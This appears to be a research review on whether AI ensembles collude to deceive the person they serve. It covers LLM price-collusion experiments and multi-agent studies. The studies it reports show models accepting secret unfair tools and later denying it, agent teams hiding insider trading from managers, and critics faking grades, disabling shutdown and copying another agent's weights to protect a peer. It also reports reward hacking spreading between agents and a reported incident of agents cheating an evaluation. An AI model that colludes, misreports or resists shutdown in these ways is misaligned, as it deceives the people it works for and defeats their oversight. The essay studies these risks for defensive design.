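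The proposers may not need to tell the same lie. A majority vote favors a lie that several of them share, but a judging model or the engineer will pick one diagnosis out of five. If all the proposers are trying to hide the bug in the library, one can blame the cache, another the database connections and a third the hardware. The engineer will then act on a false diagnosis whichever one is chosen, as long as no proposer mentions the library and her checks don't reveal the bug. Each proposer still has to rely on the others not to mention the library.

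## Does making the systems different stop them colluding?

Drexler expects systems with different histories and aims to find collusion harder. The best measurements of this come from simulated markets in which AI systems set prices for competing sellers. Each system is told to maximise its own seller's profit. Its instructions don't mention cooperating, and it can't message its rivals. If prices rise above the competitive level, the sellers gain at the buyers' expense, much as lying proposers would gain at the engineer's. Collusion is much easier to measure in prices than in false diagnoses, because economists can calculate the competitive price and the price that would maximise the sellers' combined profit, then see how far the sellers have moved from the first towards the second.

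### Sellers that keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that set prices using Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation and updates it by trial and error. The programs started with no information about the market. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the level that would maximize their joint profit. If one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while before both gradually returned to the high price. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers, but still substantial. It also remained substantial when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand.

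Calvano and colleagues treat punishment as the sign of real collusion, because high prices alone could have another cause. In an older experiment, programs that had no memory of past actions, and so could not punish anyone, also held back output, probably because they had failed to learn what was profitable.

Language models can collude without the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.92. When the prompt pointed out that lower prices usually sell more, the sellers ended at about 1.69 on average. When it stressed profit instead, they charged considerably more, sometimes above 1.92. GPT-5.2, a newer model, still averaged 1.79 with the profit prompt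 in February 2026.

The sellers wrote plans for later rounds, which let Fish and colleagues test one possible cause. They rewound the runs to early rounds, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. Its price rose by about 5% of the markup at the joint optimum. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Avoiding a price war therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though the measured effect is small.

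### How punishment can sustain a high price

*Who Leads and Who Collects* uses a version of this market with four sellers. The share of potential buyers who choose seller i depends on everyone's price:

qᵢ = exp(4(2 − pᵢ))/(1 + Σ exp(4(2 − pⱼ))).

The sum runs over all four sellers, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Joint profit is highest at a price of 2.05, where each seller serves 19% of buyers and makes 1.05 on each, so it earns 0.20 a period. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50, it serves 68% of buyers and earns 0.34, while each rival's profit drops to 0.08. If all four compete afterwards, the price falls to 1.33 and each earns 0.08 a period.

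Suppose a seller gives each period's profit δ times the weight of the previous period's. Holding the high price forever is worth 0.20/(1 − δ). Undercutting once and competing forever after is worth 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good if

0.20 ≥ 0.34(1 − δ) + 0.08δ,

which is true when δ is at least 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. The most profitable cut, to about 1.60, raises this threshold slightly, to 0.56. A seller that cares only about the current period has a δ of zero and always undercuts.

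The threat of competition also works only if rivals notice the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives a formula for the case where they detect it with probability ρ. With the numbers above, the threshold becomes

0.14/(0.14 + 0.12ρ).

δ has to be at least 0.70 if rivals notice half of all cuts, and at least 0.92 if they notice one in ten. Impatience and poor information should therefore both make collusion harder.

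### Sellers with different aims, information or methods

The same study tested these predictions with two sellers, usually both run by a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers set each seller's patience in its prompt and ran each arrangement ten times, with up to 1,000 periods per run.

| The two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only current profit | 10% |
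| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Patient language model and Q-learning program | 2% if the program is fixed, 8% if it keeps learning |
| Both patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 21% |
| Both value only current profit | About 0% |

In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices tended to stay at 1.60. The better-informed seller tried a higher price, got no response, and then settled at 1.55 to take some of the other seller's customers.

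The Q-learning program disrupted collusion more thoroughly, and prices never settled. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program, which had trained against a copy of itself, kept jumping between prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites some similar evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose when both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

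The difference in size had almost no effect on the final price, although the sellers took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Both had learned to reason from the same DeepSeek system, so they may have been more alike than their sizes suggest.

These results don't show that difference itself prevents collusion. The average price was 1.80 with two patient sellers, 1.47 with two impatient ones, and 1.62 with one of each, which is close to halfway between. The whole drop from 1.80 to 1.62 could be due to one seller having no interest in the future, and making the other impatient too would have lowered prices further. The difference in patience was also extreme. When Fish and colleagues told both GPT-4 sellers only that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price stayed at about 1.69.

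Hiding information from the programs does not reliably prevent collusion either. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, learning programs that could see only their own past prices still kept prices high, by learning to punish themselves for leaving the high price. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021), programs with an imperfect view of their rivals also used temporary punishments, sometimes after a drop in demand that none of them had caused.

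The DeepSeek results also held only partly for GPT-5-mini. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers averaged 2.31, and prices again fell when the sellers differed, to 2.00 with unequal patience and 2.09 with unequal information. But all three figures are above the best joint price of 1.92, so buyers would have been better off facing a single profit-maximising monopolist. Two impatient copies charged 1.05, barely more than cost. GPT-5-mini's prices served its own profits so badly that it is a poor test of the theory, though real proposers might make similar mistakes.

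### Adding more sellers

The same study reports price increases for groups of two to five patient DeepSeek sellers, including the fall from 36% to 3% mentioned earlier. It measures all of them against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price would be lower with more sellers, and the correct one for each group can be calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Reported increase | Corrected increase |
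|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

In the corrected figures, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but their prices were still well above the competitive level. The figure for five is an underestimate because it uses the lowest price in the final period of each run.

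Three sellers colluded most successfully, ending at 2.00, exactly the best joint price for three. But 2.00 is also a round number, so they may have chosen it as a focal point whatever the optimum was. More sellers should generally make collusion harder, but going from two to three increased it here, so an engineer with five proposers can't assume that five is enough to prevent it.

### Models from different developers

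*Who Leads and Who Collects* comes closest to testing the engineer's mixed ensemble. It filled the four-seller market with cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in 11 combinations with 20 runs of 200 periods each. Its collusion index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the maximum joint profit. The third column below compares each mixed market with the average of its members' own single-model markets.

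| Sellers | Collusion index | Difference from single-model markets | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | +0.16 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | +0.25 | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | +0.06 | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | −0.19 | 1.56 |
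| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | −0.36 | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | −0.15 | 1.55 |
| One of each | 0.02 | −0.38 | 1.41 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most collusive market was a mixed one, Gemini with Claude.

A low index doesn't always mean low prices, because the index also falls when sellers charge so much that they lose customers. The GPT sellers did this, scoring below zero while charging the highest average price in the study. The average price is 1.72 across the mixed markets and 2.08 across the single-model ones, which makes mixing look more helpful than the index does. But most of that gap comes from the GPT sellers. In markets without them, the average is 1.82 for mixed markets and 1.90 for single-model ones.

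Only the market with one model from each developer was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Half of its runs ended near the competitive profit. This result is somewhat fragile, because after a correction for testing seven mixed markets, it is still significant under one statistical test but not under another.

The models' pricing habits explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods. After that, Gemini sellers changed their price in only 8% of periods and Claude sellers in 3%. Prices in markets with a Gemini seller started higher and so tended to settle higher, while DeepSeek's frequent cuts pulled Claude's prices down.

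Retaliation was rare once prices had settled. After a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In their shared market, DeepSeek charged slightly less than Gemini and earned more, and Gemini mostly didn't retaliate. So prices probably stayed high partly because of inertia rather than the threat of punishment. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

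*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different kind of market. Two sellers each decided how much to produce of two products, and they could collude by each leaving one product to the other. On a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), pairs running the same model averaged between 2.80 and 3.20, while pairs with models from different developers averaged between 2.93 and 3.60. GPT-5 Mini paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, though each model had scored below 3 when paired with a copy of itself.

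The enforcement mentioned earlier made much more difference than changing the models. Warnings, fines and suspensions lowered the average score from 3.10 to 1.82, while a written ban on collusion lowered it only to 3.02. Written instructions can work, though. In the two-seller market, GPT-5-mini's prices fell almost to cost when its prompt included an instruction to avoid collusion. An engineer who relied on such an instruction would have to test it with her own models.

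### Which differences matter?

The studies varied different things, so their findings conflict less than they first appear to. Collusion weakened when one seller had less to gain from waiting, couldn't see what its rival was doing, or used a method that didn't respond to the other's signals. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Gemini and Claude came from different companies, but both pursued long-run profit, had the same price history and rarely changed their prices after the first 30 periods.

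A difference in instructions can be just as superficial. When Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 seller the profit prompt and the other the prompt about lower prices, the two still had the same goal, and both charged more than the competitive price. The second seller charged less than the first and earned more.

Developers can affect collusion indirectly, because they determine a model's habits. That would explain why mixing models raised collusion in some markets and lowered it in others. As with shared mistakes, an engineer would have to test the particular group of models rather than rely on which companies made them.

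No seller in these experiments had a reason to want low prices. A participant that earned more when buyers paid less would be the equivalent of a critic rewarded for finding faults. Unequal patience creates a much weaker conflict, because even the impatient seller wants its rival to charge a high price. The market experiments therefore did not test opposed incentives, the difference that seems most likely to prevent collusion.

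### From repeated prices to single answers

The engineer's proposers answer one question each and never see one another's past answers. A seller in that position would always gain by undercutting its rivals, because it would have no future profit to lose and they could not punish it. The DeepSeek sellers that valued only current profit behaved this way and charged the competitive price.

A joint lie, however, may not need punishment to hold it together. In the market, a seller that defects earns 0.34 instead of 0.20, so only the prospect of later losses can deter it. In the earlier example of a single joint lie, success was worth 10 points to each proposer and a truthful answer was worth 1. A proposer that expects the others to lie therefore does better by lying too, even if nobody can punish it for telling the truth. Removing the proposers' memory doesn't change that incentive.

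A large enough reward for confirmed reports of collusion, as in a leniency programme, would let a proposer gain immediately by breaking ranks, as a firm can in a market. If the proposers also had no memory of earlier rounds, they could not punish the one that reported, so the reward and the lack of memory work much better together than either does alone.

In one respect, markets make defection look more effective than it would be in an ensemble. Buyers can easily see which price is lower, so a seller that undercuts the others wins customers immediately. The selector in an ensemble has a harder job, and a truthful proposer gains nothing if the selector prefers a well-written false diagnosis.

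The sellers set their opening prices with no history to go on, so these prices are the closest thing in these experiments to single answers. All 220 Gemini sellers chose 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers chose 2.50. This fits the earlier matching experiments, in which copies of one model gave the same answer more often than different models did, but it isn't evidence of collusion, because the sellers didn't yet know how buyers would respond. The Gemini and Claude sellers closed the gap between their prices by watching each other for several periods, which isolated proposers can't do. Mixing developers could therefore be more effective at preventing a lie that several proposers have to match on a single question than it was at preventing high prices in a repeated market.

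One unpredictable member might also disrupt collusion that needs every member to cooperate. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. If proposers can't predict what one of them will say, they have less reason to risk a lie that it could expose. An unpredictable proposer isn't necessarily honest, though, and it may also give worse answers to ordinary questions.

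The sellers' behaviour also may not predict how proposers would behave, because collusion would harm a different party. The sellers were told to make money, and high prices did that at the expense of buyers they never dealt with as users. Proposers that deceived the engineer would be working against the person who had asked for their help. A model that readily colludes in a market might refuse to deceive the engineer, and one that competes hard on price might still protect another model.

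## Do current AI models side with each other against the user?

Experiments with games, simulated offices and software teams resemble the engineer's problem more closely than price-setting experiments do, because some of the agents in them break rules or mislead the people they work for. Several kinds of behaviour in them can look like models siding with each other, and the engineer would need a different remedy for each. Two agents may strike a deal at others' expense, which is collusion. A critic may shield the model it is grading without that model's involvement. An agent may cheat because it saw another agent succeed by cheating, or a team may miss a danger because each member left it to somebody else.

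### Accepting a secret advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) used two four-player games to test whether models would collude when they were free to decline. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players pick apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Players can also freeze each other for five steps.

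A model was offered either a private channel to one other player or private hints for the two of them. It was told that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. If the model accepted, it picked a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. There was no penalty for refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Their instructions to maximise survival and points explain only part of this. Without them, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time but still accepted the channel every time.

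Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer but usually chose Claude as their partner, so Claude's refusals blocked most of the alliances they tried to form. GPT-4.1 ended up with a working channel 30% of the time and working hints 3% of the time, compared with 23% and 5% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1 to share the hints and formed an alliance after at least 97% of its offers.

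A single model that refuses to collude can block a lot of collusion, but only if the others need its cooperation. Under a majority vote, the engineer's other proposers could exclude the refuser, as Gemini did. Drexler's defector must also give the selector a true answer as well as refuse.

The refusals depended heavily on how the offer was worded. Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the offer in neutral language that still described the access as private and exclusive but did not mention the unfairness. They also tested four newer models.

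| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Under the same neutral wording, the two models that had originally refused accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time, so they were not agreeing to everything described neutrally. An engineer therefore can't count on a model to defect just because it once turned down an openly unfair offer. A proposal to give her a false diagnosis may be harder to describe innocently than a private channel, but the study did not test that.

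Asking the models afterwards would not reliably reveal an alliance either. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. When the questioner could see only the model's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the private tools. The two OpenAI models denied it up to 47% of the time, depending on the tool and on whether admitting it lost them points, and Claude Opus 5 never denied it. Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials were not specific to collusion.

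To see what models do with such tools, Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open models play the games. In Liar's Bar, challenging a claim is roughly what a critic does in an ensemble. Once two players had a private channel, they challenged claims 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. In 74% of their private messages, they agreed not to challenge each other. Critics that could talk privately to proposers might make similar deals.

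### Planning to collude and doing it

The agents in *Colosseum* are supposed to cooperate. A team divides up things like software tasks, hospital supplies or meeting times, and two randomly chosen members also get a private channel. Their instructions don't mention favouring each other, and the channel has a neutral description.

One measure of collusion in these tests is the pair's advantage over the rest of the team. An agent's regret is the reward it missed by not taking its best option, given what everyone else did. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's own. If the others' average regret is 4 points and the pair's is 1, the pair's advantage is 3. A judging model also reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

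With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models tested. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show some increase by chance, and 11 or more would do so 32% of the time. The average increase was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the messages' collusion score rose by 0.51 on average, which is very unlikely to be chance, though it rose by a full point or more for only two models.

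The private channel therefore made agents' messages more collusive but did not reliably lead them to collude. *Colosseum* calls this gap "collusion on paper", and it also appeared when the pair had instructions to maximise their joint reward. With those instructions, the messages of 15 models became at least one point more collusive, and the pair's advantage rose for 15 models. These may not be the same 15 models, so up to four may have planned to collude and gained nothing from it. Two Kimi K2 agents with such instructions gained little even when they chose their tasks first, apparently because they overlooked better options.

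One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show an effect in its actions, gaining a clear advantage from the channel over 50 runs. However, the researchers chose it for the longer test because its earlier result was high. A pair with an extra channel may also do better simply because it can communicate more, and the experiment can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy.

A colluder's position in the team also mattered. In the hospital task, pairs instructed to pursue their own goals succeeded more reliably when one of them controlled the shared supplies. The judging model has similar control in an ensemble, so the engineer has good reason not to use a proposer, or a model closely related to one, as the judge.

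Teams can also deceive the person they report to. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models a simulated job managing investments and an insider tip about an upcoming merger. Either one agent did the whole job, or three agents divided it into gathering information, recommending a trade and making the decision. No instruction told them to use or hide the tip, although some told them to put profit first.

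| | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, hid the reason and kept hiding it when the manager asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the rate of lying among those that traded on the tip, which was 88% for single agents and 91% for teams. Working in a team made agents much more likely to trade on the tip, but barely changed how often those that traded lied about it. Onyame and colleagues also found shared cover stories in the team discussions. Drexler's proposers are supposed to have a competitive reason to expose such a lie, but these agents had none because they worked towards one goal and saw each other's messages.

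### Critics that protect another model

Drexler relies on critics to expose false answers, so a critic that covers for proposers could defeat much of the design. Potter and colleagues tested a related danger in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). In one scenario, a model at a fictional company marks 20 answers by another AI agent, and company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below a certain threshold. In another, the model grades the agent's financial results from A to C, and a C leads to shutdown. An honest critic would fail the agent in both. The model has a record in its memory of how well the two cooperated in earlier games, but nobody asks it to protect the other agent.

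Some critics gave false marks. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, in order to lift the other agent above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would lead to a shutdown, so the user at least knows that the evaluation is missing.

The study's most striking rates are for behaviour other than misreporting performance. Gemini 3 Flash switched off the shutdown mechanism for a friendly agent in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied another agent's parameters to a different server in up to 97%. The engineer's critics would normally lack the access to do either.

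*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study with five of the original models. Critics again tilted their evaluations in the other agent's favour, and did so more after friendly past interactions. The sizes of the effects were less stable, with rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 within 10 points of the originals but those for Gemini 3 Flash more than 20 points away. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so its developer may have altered the model in the meantime.

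Results also vary with the model and its settings. When the replication gave models more time to reason, Gemini 3 Flash copied the other agent's parameters more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. In a separate test of four models, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that some worked around the instructions, some refused on principle and some complied.

*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the researchers suggested the models might be averse to harming others or might feel something like "AI solidarity". The replication is evidence against solidarity, because critics protected a human employee who would lose their job about as much as they protected an AI agent. A general reluctance to cause harm would fit both results, though it would still make the evaluation false.

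This behaviour is collusion only if both models cooperate, and the protected agent in these scenarios doesn't coordinate with the critic or promise anything in return. The engineer can weaken the critic's motive by not telling it who wrote each proposal, what happened between the models before or what a bad review would lead to. Her ordinary decision is also much less drastic than the ones in these scenarios, since rejecting a proposed fix doesn't shut down the model that wrote it.

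The usual scenarios also differ from a mixed ensemble because the critic and the other agent normally carry the same model family's name, such as Gemini. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the follow-up study that describes this setup, also includes a version with agents from different families, which is closer to the engineer's case of one developer's model criticising another's.

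### Copying a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat after seeing others do it. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the expected wrong answer.

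Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A successful example may show an agent how to cheat as well as suggest that cheating is allowed, and a rejection only corrects the impression that it is allowed.

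Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' work. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The agents that copied a cheat expected to pass the test whether or not their teammates stayed honest. They didn't need each other to keep a secret, so the chance that a teammate would tell the truth would not deter them. Keeping the proposers apart does prevent this kind of copying, as long as the engineer also doesn't show them previously accepted answers.

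Honest agents could still slow the spread of cheating if they spoke early enough. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled the same cheat as accepted. The engineer should therefore let critics respond before she or an automatic check marks any proposal as accepted. Adding a test hidden from the proposers would also make it harder to pass with a fix built only for the visible test.

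Models differed here as well. About 16,000 of the 20,111 agents in the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The other OpenAI models also cheated much more after seeing an accepted cheat. In the 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw one, it never cheated and always reported the faulty test. But Claude models don't reliably resist copying cheats. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier one, Opus 4.7, copied them far more often than GPT-5.5.

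### Leaving a danger to someone else

A team can also do harm without anyone intending it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, all running the same model. The team's manager divided the project into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers.

In one project, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. No program could do both with the patient records provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The table shows how the share of sepsis cases caught changed when a team, rather than a single agent, built the program.

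| Model | Change with a team |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

The most capable model had the largest gap here. But it had the smallest gap, 3 points, in a second project, which involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The other models' gaps in that project ranged from 12 to 17 points.

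Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the sepsis teams' transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it would miss sick patients, or try to fix the problem. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for less of the gap in the news project, so neglect may not be the only cause.

No agent gained from the missed cases, and none coordinated to hide them. Each programmer kept to its own part, as users often want. But a danger that belongs to no single part can then go unaddressed, much as bystanders may each assume that someone else has called for help.

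Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the complete system, and a group chat did not reliably help either. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one programmer who was responsible for the whole program's safety and had permission to change any part of it. In the news project, Opus 4.6 teams with this remedy were still 8 points below a single agent.

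The engineer's proposers are less prone to this problem because each one tries to answer the whole question. Her critics could still have it if one checks the logs, another checks the code and a third checks the cost. She can make one critic responsible for deciding whether the whole fix is safe, and let it stop the plan until she has looked at its objection.

### How close is this to a mixed ensemble?

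*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 OpenAI incident mentioned earlier, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated and cooperated to cheat in an evaluation. The agents all came from one developer, so the incident does not show whether agents from different developers would do the same.

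The incident had real consequences, unlike the experiments. The table compares the incident and each experiment with the engineer's situation, in which models from different developers answer a question that matters to her.

| Evidence | Models from different developers together | Real stakes | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Yes, in some groups | No | No, games |
| *Colosseum* | Mostly one model per team | No | No, dividing up work |
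| Onyame and colleagues | No | No | Only a manager's question about a trade |
| Potter and colleagues | Not in the usual set-up | No | Partly, grading another agent's answers |
| Vaid | Mostly one model | No | Partly, programming problems |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | No | No | No, building software and writing proposals |
| July 2026 incident | No, one developer | Yes | No |

No study in the table combines all three features. The secret-tools study comes closest to testing whether one model from a different developer can break up collusion, but its models competed for points and had no user to deceive. Potter and colleagues' scenarios involve misleading a user about the quality of answers, but the critic and the agent usually come from the same model family.

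Simulated stakes could make models look worse or better than they would be in real use. A model might treat deception in a game as part of the game, or it might behave well because it suspects a test. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the private channel every time under neutral wording, but refused it every time the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one that could not see its decision.
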